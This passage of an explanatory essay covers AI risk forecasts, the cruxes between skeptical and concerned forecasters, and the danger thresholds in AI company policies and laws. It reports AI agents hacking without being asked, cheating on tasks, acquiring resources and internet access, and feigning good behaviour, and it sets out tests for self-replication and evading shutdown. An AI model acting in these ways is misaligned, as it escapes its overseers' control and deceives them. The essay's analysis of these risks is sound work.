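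Even so, learning what METR found would not bring the skeptics and the concerned participants very close. In the researchers' example, Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and they would be further apart. If it did not, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. On average, they could expect their disagreement to shrink by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point, and all of that would come from the case in which METR did not find the abilities.

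### How far each side said it would move

The table gives each group's median answer to eight of the questions. The medians in different columns can come from different people, so the answers in a row may not be as consistent as one person's beliefs should be.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
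|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds replication, resource acquisition and evasion of shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 17% / 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| The computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| A developer disables a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
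| AI solves one of the most famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The typical superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

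The METR finding would make the typical skeptic about ten times as worried. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded most skeptics, but a demonstration that confirmed the theory would carry weight with them. Among the concerned participants, some would worry more because the finding would mean dangerous AI was closer than they had thought, while others would worry less because the evaluators had caught the problem in time.

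The row on two disasters is odder. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, would have to be ten times as bad. After an hour's thought, the typical concerned participant said these disasters would make a catastrophe less likely, perhaps because they would frighten governments into acting. In ten-minute answers to the same question, the typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe had been 37%. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the group has not yet settled whether such disasters would make humanity's survival more or less likely.

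Six questions had no value for the typical member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing before AI models go into use. Another was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models adopting goals such as self-preservation as a means to other ends. One concerned participant thought such examples were too easy to produce to mean much.

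These numbers are uncertain. Each side had only eleven people, the researchers could not reliably rank many of the cruxes against one another, and nobody knows whether people can accurately judge how likely one event would be if another happened. There is some reason to doubt that they can. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project gave the public and political response to AI as the reason.

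### Why neither side converged

Over two months, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute little of this change to the discussions. They also don't think a lack of effort explains why the forecasts moved so little, since the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

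Part of the reason is that a person who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, if they are consistent, expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, so no question about the next few years can look very important to them.

Most of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the typical concerned participant said 2045 and the typical skeptic 2450. Their expectations for the next thousand years were similar. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, of at least one of a set of terrible outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while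 the skeptics spread it over the centuries.

The underlying disagreement was about which kinds of argument to trust. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as predicted. The concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary for AI to kill everyone or for people to live safely beside something smarter than they are. Each group also said it would learn a great deal if its own kind of expert changed their minds, but the typical skeptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed theirs.

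The skeptics and the concerned group may have disagreed less about what to do than about the risk. The typical skeptic put the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century at 1%, while the concerned group put it at 32%. But one skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of such an event calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If others agreed, both groups could have signed an if-then commitment.

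### Which cruxes events have settled

Most of these questions run until 2030, but one has already been resolved. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both of the latter lists, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. In 2023, the skeptics had put the chance of such a solution at 20% and the concerned group had put it at 10%. Neither group expected the result to change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe much. Someone who now feels that the proof must mean danger is near, or who dismisses it after saying for years that AI could never do such a thing, can check that reaction against what they wrote down before.

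The proof also came early. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the typical expert had given AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

The crux about a developer disabling a system shows how wording can leave it unclear, even after the event, whether a crux has been met. Its list of power-seeking behaviours includes hacking that nobody asked for, which OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The developer must also have tried "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" that cost at least $10 million. The participants never said whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system if the company keeps using the model that ran them. If it does count, the typical concerned participant would have moved to 30%.

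METR's crux is harder to satisfy, since it requires all three abilities and an evaluator's conclusion. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe agents that spent the summer coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This is direct evidence about one of the three abilities, acquiring resources, but a model with that ability may still be unable to copy itself or survive an attempt to switch it off.

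Another crux was whether an AI system would be more accurate in 2030 than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, AI on the forecasting site Metaculus seemed to be approaching the accuracy of all users' combined forecast but was still well behind the professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against papers that claim AI has already caught up, because they often test models on questions whose answers were already known and may have leaked to the model.

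The Forecasting Research Institute has continued this work. According to its list of posts, in August 2024 it published Conditional Trees, a project that uses experts' forecasts to find the sequence of questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions in waves. Readers soon found that the institute had presented one result as respondents' own beliefs, when the question was about what a later panel would conclude. The institute corrected its report.

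Experts and superforecasters on the panel largely agree on some questions. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all the desk work in every desk-based occupation. If AGI arrives, the typical expert expects it around 2050. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups also thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. The institute finished that survey on 10 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot have influenced these forecasts.

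### What skeptics have said would move them

Few prominent skeptics have published a full list of what would change their minds, and the conditions they have published are mostly abilities. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of today's AI, offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would still be unable to do five things in 2029: follow a film well enough to answer questions about it reliably, do the same with a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's instructions, and turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. In December 2024 he made another bet, with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, covering ten tasks and running to the end of 2027.

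AI looks close to meeting the condition on proofs in Marcus's list, because it now routinely produces computer-checked versions of new research results. Whether it meets the condition on code depends on how strictly a judge reads "bug-free" and "reliably", and the cooking condition looks furthest off. If AI met every condition, Marcus would have to change his mind about what the technology can do. But he has long worried about harm from AI, including unreliable AI, and he might reasonably say that his view of the danger had never depended on its capabilities.

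In May 2024, Yann LeCun wrote that before anyone urgently works out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, there should be at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. AI can prove theorems and cats cannot, so by one reading AI met this condition some time ago. LeCun was thinking of how a cat understands and plans in the physical world, and by that reading it is still an open question whether AI has met it. Both readings remain possible because he did not name a test.

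Narayanan and Kapoor gave a clearer answer in November 2025, in a joint statement with the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, who expect superintelligence soon. Both sides agreed that if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" in the near future, AI would not be a normal technology. That has not happened by any definition as demanding as the forecasting institute's. Anyone who waits for strong AGI before accepting that AI is not normal will have little time left to prepare, so this condition needs to be paired with an earlier sign.

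Two of the anonymous skeptics in the 2023 experiment said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data in ways similar to humans. Developers now train models on images, sound and video, but whether this is similar to how a child learns is the kind of question people answer afterwards in whatever way suits them.

### What would reassure the concerned

The concerned participants in the same experiment named several developments that would lower their risk estimates. The strongest was a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It would lower the typical concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%. An AI model that never described violence whatever anyone typed, with sound theory to explain why, would lower it to 8%, because building one would require a far better understanding of how models work. An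 enforced international pause of at least six months would lower it to 9%, and a fall in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would lower it to 10%.

A skeptic can fairly complain about this list. The concerned side would choose the panel that decides whether alignment was solved, and skeptics said that its verdict would not change their minds at all. Observations of AI itself would move the concerned side much less. If no evaluator found the three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, after more than seven years of progress, the typical concerned participant would lower their estimate only from 25% to 22.8%. That is consistent with expecting the danger later. But someone who holds that view should say how many more years without such findings would bring their estimate down to 10%, or the skeptic will suspect that no number of years would be enough.

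The incidents that Yudkowsky and colleagues list from a bad year are serious, but a list of alarming events persuades a doubter only if it also includes those that its compilers expected and that never happened.

### Bets, joint experiments and promises nobody wrote

A bet makes people careful about wording, and they lose money if they are wrong. No one could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the bet has to be on a crux. On the METR question, suppose the concerned person pays $10 if the answer is no and the skeptic pays $90 if it is yes. At their median probabilities of yes, 25% and 1%, the concerned person expects to gain $15 and the skeptic $9, so both should accept.

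Winning a bet shows who predicted better, but the two sides may still disagree about what the event means. For example, a skeptic who had bet against people concerned about AI on the famous mathematics problem would have won without showing anything about whether AI is dangerous.

A long run of predictions has also not yet shown which camp to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants in a 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

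A jointly designed experiment goes further than a bet. Two opponents, such as LeCun and Yudkowsky, would look for a test on which they predict different results. People from both camps would run it, and the loser would concede in public. Finding the test is the hard part. In the 2023 experiment, the questions most informative to the skeptics barely overlapped with those most informative to the concerned group, apart from each group's interest in its own experts. A good joint experiment may therefore have two parts, one chosen for each side.

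Researchers can also commit to predictions without an opponent. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, set out nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack might occur. Anyone will be able to check them against a real attack, which most warnings don't allow. But the predictions don't cover whether an attack will happen, and they will remain untested if none does.

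*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* presents the opposing view that many feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. The two sides could agree now on what investigators should check after an attack, such as whether the attackers could have done the same with a search engine.

Some people also propose keeping the if-then commitments that a sensible person would have written in 2020, even though nobody made them. One example is a commitment to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers or feign good behaviour. AI models have since done such things or come close, so on this view companies should pause until safety researchers agree on a remedy. The proposal addresses a real failing, which is that people get used to each new sign as it arrives, and what would have alarmed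 them six years ago becomes ordinary news.

But whoever writes the imaginary promise now already knows what has happened. They will naturally remember the triggers that went off and forget those that did not, which pre-registration is supposed to prevent. The only fair version uses what people actually wrote beforehand, including the 2023 forecasts, and holds both sides to it. Participants who said that a great mathematical proof would not change their estimates are not committed to changing them, however astonishing they found the proof when it came.

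### A complete trigger

People often propose vague triggers, such as "If AI starts escaping our control, skeptics will have to take the danger seriously and somebody will have to step in." Both sides could sign this today and still be arguing in ten years. The table makes the trigger specific, starting from the METR crux. The numbers are illustrative, and two real opponents would negotiate all of them.

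| Field | What the vague version offers | The repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | AI is "escaping our control" | Without human help, a model can start a working copy of itself on outside computers, obtain what the copy needs, and keep it running for seven days while a security team tries to shut it down |
| Measure | None | Successes in 50 attempts, spread over five sealed networks that imitate real ones. An older model that both sides agree lacks the ability takes the same test |
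| Elicitation effort | None | At least 1,000 staff hours on prompts, tools and further training, using a version without trained refusals. The concerned side nominates some of the team |
| Passing result | It "starts" | Five or more successes. After one to four, the team makes 200 more attempts, and 20 successes count as a pass |
| Judge | Whoever is arguing | One person from each side and a third whom those two choose. They read the records without knowing which model produced them |
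| Deadline | None | The best models of three named developers, every six months from June 2027 to December 2028 |
| Promised change in belief | "Take the danger seriously" | After a pass, the skeptic goes from 0.12% to 1% and the concerned person from 20% to 30% |
| Promised action | "Somebody will have to step in" | After a pass, the skeptic publicly supports a law that keeps such models off the internet until outside testers have confirmed that the developer can contain them |
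| Negative result | None | If no model passes by the deadline, the skeptic goes to 0.10% and the concerned person to 15.7%, and for a year the concerned person stops citing self-replication as a reason to halt training |

The hypothesis defines terms that people would otherwise dispute. The original crux left evaluators to decide what "effective" and "successfully" meant, but here "successfully" means lasting seven days against a team that is trying to stop the model. Running the test on the older model helps catch a badly built test. If the older model passes too, something is wrong with the networks and the result is void.

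A test is also void if the testers put in less elicitation effort than they promised, so nobody can cite its low score as reassurance. With a place on the team, the concerned side cannot complain later that the testers did not try. The judges can likewise protect the skeptic by checking that no human gave the model a hint.

A threshold of five successes in 50 attempts separates ability from luck fairly well, provided the attempts are independent. A model that succeeds one time in five would pass about 98% of the time. A model that succeeds one time in a hundred would pass only about 0.015% of the time, and its chance of passing at least one of the twelve tests before the deadline would be roughly 0.2%. Fifty failures are reasonable evidence that the model succeeds in less than about 6% of attempts, but they do not prove that the ability is absent, and even a rate that low could matter if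 thousands of copies were trying.

Choosing the judges requires as much care as choosing the number. In the 2023 experiment, researchers at Open Philanthropy or a similar group were to decide which evaluators counted for the METR question. A skeptic might object, since Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended people for the concerned side. The institute used a better model for a question about AI regulation, arranging a panel with equal numbers of nominees from both camps.

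If the skeptic thinks a pass has a 2% chance and the concerned person thinks it has a 30% chance, then the beliefs each has promised to hold after a pass or a fail average out to what that person believed before the test, as Yudkowsky's law requires.

The promised action is a public statement rather than a halt to training, because people can promise only what is in their power. A skeptic cannot stop a company from training its next model, and a developer would have to sign a separate promise to stop. The action matters more than the belief because nobody can check what a person privately thinks, and the 2023 participants were not very good at predicting their own beliefs.

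A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not meet this trigger unless the agents also kept copies of themselves running on the other company's computers for a week. Someone who thinks a break-in alone should count would need to write a different trigger before the next break-in.

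## The danger thresholds in company policies and laws

AI companies have been publishing danger thresholds since 2023, and lawmakers have written others into law. Nearly all describe a dangerous ability or a level of harm, and most state what should happen once the threshold is reached. They rarely specify a test, a deadline or who judges the result, so a company can usually decide for itself whether its model has reached the threshold.

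### What makes a good threshold

Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the early company policies explained little about how the companies had chosen their thresholds. He proposed five criteria for choosing them.

A threshold should rest on a plausible threat model, which is an account of how an AI model with the ability in question would add to the risks society already faces if anyone could use it without special precautions. The threshold should also call for precautions that are difficult to put in place, such as stopping every user from talking the model out of its refusals or protecting its weights from a determined thief. If an easy measure removes the risk, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks plausible, without making an elaborate promise in advance.

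The potential damage should be very large. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. These estimates have to account for how people would respond once they saw what the model could do. For example, if a model were good at fraud, banks might respond to the first cases by improving their detection before the losses became enormous.

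The description should be specific enough for testers to design a limit evaluation, which is the hardest and most realistic test of the ability that they could practically run. Finally, the ability should be one that might appear fairly soon, so Karnofsky kept mostly to abilities that some people already have and imagined an AI that works through a computer, like a remote employee.

He suggested six abilities that might meet these criteria:

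- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, measured by how many people change their vote or take some other action per dollar spent
- greatly improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme
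- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it

The damage criterion has the most influence on which abilities make the list, and it is also the hardest to apply. Karnofsky acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth threat model for any of the six abilities. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in society's defences could accept all five criteria and still reject most of the abilities, because they expect countermeasures to keep the damage below $10 billion.

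OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to decide which abilities the company tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. These four criteria overlap heavily with Karnofsky's, but the fifth does not. It requires the harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This excludes damage that builds up slowly enough for people to respond, and it strongly affects whether persuasion belongs on the list.

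### The thresholds at three companies

OpenAI sets two capability levels in each domain. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, still using its April 2025 framework. Two weeks earlier, it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

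Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April 2026 and calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The table paraphrases what the three companies have written about weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

| Domain | Company and level | Threshold | What should follow |
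|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
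| | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Better security, and release only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
| | Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep the company's present protections or stronger ones |
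| | Anthropic, new weapons | Gives a well-funded team what it would otherwise need a world-leading specialist for | Extend those protections to more uses of the model, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Strong security, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
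| | OpenAI, Critical | Without a person's help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Better security, and release only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
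| | Anthropic | None | None |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI, High | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
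| | Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Still better security, and an internal decision on the remaining risk before release or high-risk internal use |
| | Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same decision, with exceptional security |
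| | Anthropic | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause | Log and analyse all critical development work, and publish a risk report that an outside expert has reviewed |

The same model can reach one company's threshold and miss another's, even though the levels look similar. A model that could replace a company's researchers at four times their cost would reach Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. A lasting threefold speed-up caused by AI research would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level, and the two companies also measure from different starting points.

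The promised actions differ even more. OpenAI says that if a model reaches its Critical threshold, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an internal body, which must also see a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. It separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that, at the threshold for automated research, a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

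Some companies also make exceptions for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas the company had earlier ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Google DeepMind's reviewers may consider whether another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. Each exception makes sense on its own, because a second dangerous model may add little to the harm the first one makes possible. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

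Two of the companies also have thresholds for loss of control. Google DeepMind has a lower kind of threshold, called a tracked capability level, for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards, which puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use the model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable of sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. A model could therefore cross the threshold when a company gives it more access, even if its abilities have not changed.

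### Ability, uplift, expected harm and computing power

The thresholds in company policies and laws vary in what they measure. An ability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, describes a task that a model can do. An uplift threshold compares what people achieve with and without the model. Under an expected-harm threshold, the assessor must also estimate how likely people are to use the ability for harm and how much damage they would do. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train the model.

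As thresholds move from compute to abilities, uplift and then expected harm, they get closer to what people are worried about but harder to measure. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will take before it begins, and can test the model's abilities once the model exists. To measure uplift, the developer must also recruit people. To estimate expected harm, it has to make assumptions about criminals, governments and defences, and no laboratory can test those assumptions.

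Astra shows how much the choice matters. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human direction. That ability alone meets the company's threshold, regardless of who would get the model or whether defenders would get it first.

A model with the same ability might not reach Google DeepMind's cyber level. An assessor would have to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with the model than without any generative AI. The added harm might not be severe if defenders used the model to repair most of the flaws before attackers could exploit them, or if the only groups able to attack with it were a few well-resourced ones that already had comparable tools. Google DeepMind cites automated cyber-defence and social adaptation as reasons for not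 recommending still stricter security at this level.

Conversely, a much weaker model that can't break into any hardened system might help tens of thousands of petty criminals attack hospitals and small firms. The added harm could reach a severe scale without the model getting close to OpenAI's Critical level, though the model might reach the company's High level by removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. No company seems to have published an assessment of one model against both sets of thresholds, so these cases are based only on how the thresholds are worded.

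An ability threshold is therefore better for settling a dispute, because two people who disagree completely about criminals and defences can still agree that a model broke into a particular system. However, a skeptic who accepts that result may still deny that it matters. An expected-harm threshold addresses that objection, but people then have to resolve their disagreement about defences before they can agree on whether a model has crossed it.

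An uplift threshold also needs a baseline, and companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares biological assistance with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. All three baselines are fixed, which is sensible because if testers compared each new model with the one before it, many small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any of them counting as significant. The exceptions for competition partly undo this protection, because they compare the new model with models already on the market.

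### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which developers must follow the rules, while describing the rules' purpose in terms of harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk.

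California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times as high. Compute is easy to count, but it becomes a poorer guide to ability as training methods improve. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as an illustration. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need only about 10^25 a little over two years later. Its developer could then stay below both thresholds with a model as capable as those the California law was meant to cover. A compute threshold is therefore useful for deciding which developers to examine, but it is a poor warning sign on its own.

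SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act uses the same casualty and damage figures.

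These figures are far lower than the ones companies use. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would count as a catastrophe under California and New York law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, which includes threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents.

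The difference matters less than it might because SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines the harm but does not order a developer to stop at 50 deaths. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds, so the companies choose which abilities would make the harm likely.

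The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes somewhat further. Signatories write their own risk tiers, but they must define them by what a model can do, include at least one tier that their model has not yet reached, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Every signatory must address four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

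In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices match the Californian law and the EU Code. The framework's risk tiers cover the same four subjects as the Code. The company's separate Preparedness Framework, which it still describes as the foundation of its approach, does not track manipulation or loss of control as separate categories. OpenAI therefore has two sets of thresholds, and a claim that a model has crossed one is ambiguous unless it specifies the document.

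Many of these documents grew out of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France, as Karnofsky noted. They agreed to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is the clearest if-then commitment that so many companies have made together, but it is voluntary and lets each company decide what level of risk is intolerable.

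### Vague thresholds and drifting ones

In 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had said in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or named the capability at which they would pause development.

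METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development and seven whose policies address elicitation. Although these counts look more favourable, they are compatible with the earlier finding, because a company can promise to halt when its safeguards are inadequate without naming the ability that would make them inadequate. If a policy ignores elicitation, its developer can stay below any threshold by making little effort to draw out a model's abilities during testing.

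OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is vaguely worded, because it requires a model to succeed against "many" hardened critical systems. In the expert-led tests that OpenAI describes, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Under this wording, a company that wanted to release its model without delay could have argued that two systems are not many. OpenAI, which also had benchmark results to go on, chose the more cautious reading.

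The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the structure of the April 2025 text more sensible than the old one but expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, the only domain where reaching the High level triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. It also objects that the text does not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Even a precise threshold is of little use if any safeguard, however weak, would meet the company's commitment.

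AI researchers disagree about whether more concrete thresholds would help. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and published the results in 2026. Nearly all favoured more transparency from developers, but they split on whether regulators should set red lines, meaning limits that AI must not cross. One difficulty is that a limit concrete enough to test tends to match the danger poorly. A model may cross it harmlessly, or the danger may arise in a way the limit does not cover.

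The history of self-replication as a threshold supports the doubters. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later the company made it only a checkpoint for further tests, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first considered did not require those safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI moved the same ability to its research categories, which cover abilities that it studies but does not think it understands well enough to track. Yet in the 2023 forecasting experiment, a finding that models could replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown was the crux most likely to bring the two sides closer together.

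Both companies may have been right. Copying files to another computer is easier than keeping a model running there while people try to stop it, and an early threshold that doesn't separate the two will be crossed too soon. But skeptics will remember that companies once called this ability a danger sign and then changed their minds, and concerned people will remember that this happened as models improved.

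Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research several times, including in April 2026, to fit its intention better, and again in July. The July version settles a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools brought it back to normal. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the overall rate would not have risen and there is a strong argument that the existing trend will continue. Anthropic adds that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

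The reasoning is sound if the danger is the speed of progress, but less convincing if the danger is that people depend on AI systems to do the research, since they would depend on them just as much in the slowed-down world. Anthropic partly addresses the second danger with a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily.

Anthropic's threshold of doubling the rate of progress is also more demanding than it sounds, because it means two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year (three times as much hardware and three times the efficiency), it would have to grow 81-fold in a doubled year, not 18-fold. The company measures the doubling against the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

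Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has changed a threshold to correct a flaw or to keep its next model from crossing it. Anthropic at least records each change and gives reasons. Outsiders could judge a change better if the company also published how its current models would fare under the old wording and the new one. Nobody would have reason to suspect a change that left the results the same, and the company would have to defend one that altered them.

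### Persuasion

Persuasion is the hardest ability to set a threshold for, because its harm is unusually difficult to measure even though the ability itself is unusually easy to measure. Researchers can have a chatbot argue with thousands of people and record whether they change their minds.

Karnofsky included persuasion among his six abilities, and OpenAI's first framework also tracked it. A model at that framework's Critical level would have been able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. According to Fortune, the company would instead handle the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and monitoring released models for violations.

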